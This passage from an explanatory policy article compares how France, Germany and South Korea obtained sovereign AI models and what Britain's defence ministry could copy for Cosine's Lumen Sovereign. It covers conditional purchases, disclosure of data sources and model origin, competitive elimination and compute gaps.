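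Mistral keeps control of its models but publishes the weights of many of them. These models include Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, which has 675 billion parameters and a licence that lets anyone use and change it. If Mistral failed or fell out with the ministry, the armed forces could keep running that model, but they would have to find someone else to improve it.

### What Britain could copy

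A French-style purchase needs a supplier with a product ready to sell. Mistral had been releasing models for more than two years when it got its agreement, and had raised €1.7 billion in a single funding round in September 2025. Cosine has far less money and has not finished Lumen Sovereign. The Ministry of Defence could still make a conditional promise, for example to buy a set number of licences if the model passed agreed tests on Ada code and came with a full account of its origin. The government has already used this method for British AI chips.

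Cosine would find it harder to publish its weights because it needs income from licences, whereas German taxpayers have already paid for Soofi S. But it could publish a list of data sources like the German one without giving its product away. A submarine builder could use that list and a weight comparison like Korea's to check most of what it needs to know about the model's origin. If Cosine did start from a foreign model, the list would have to name that model, and the original developer's data would probably remain unknown.

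Competitive elimination would suit Britain least at the moment. South Korea could remove Naver and Motif and still have three serious teams. The British government gave computing time to six start-ups in April, but they were doing different work. Splitting Cosine's 500,000 GPU-hours among several rivals would have left each with too little for a large model. A cheaper contest could test finished models, comparing Lumen Sovereign with Mistral's and other open-weight models on the same defence tasks.

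It is unfair to compare the British and Korean results directly because the Korean teams have much more computing power. A thousand B200s running for six months provide about 4.4 million GPU-hours, equivalent to roughly 10 million on Isambard-AI, or 20 times Cosine's grant. Lee does not make clear whether each team gets a thousand chips or all three share them, but even a third would be nearly seven times Cosine's grant. South Korea's economy is only about half the size of Britain's, so the gap reflects Britain's spending choices more than a lack of money. South Korea also makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia's chips need, which gives it bargaining power that Britain lacks.

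The Korean teams also started about eight months before Cosine got its computing time, and they have been through two rounds of public testing. Soofi S took about eight months from Deutsche Telekom's contract to the July report, but it is a much smaller model and was still not on general release in September. Cosine should therefore not look slow if Lumen Sovereign arrives in early 2027. A fairer comparison is what each project has disclosed so far. The Germans have published their data sources and an embarrassing mistake, and the Koreans have published scores and a reason for each elimination. Cosine could disclose as much as either before its model is finished, starting with the name of the model it is enlarging.
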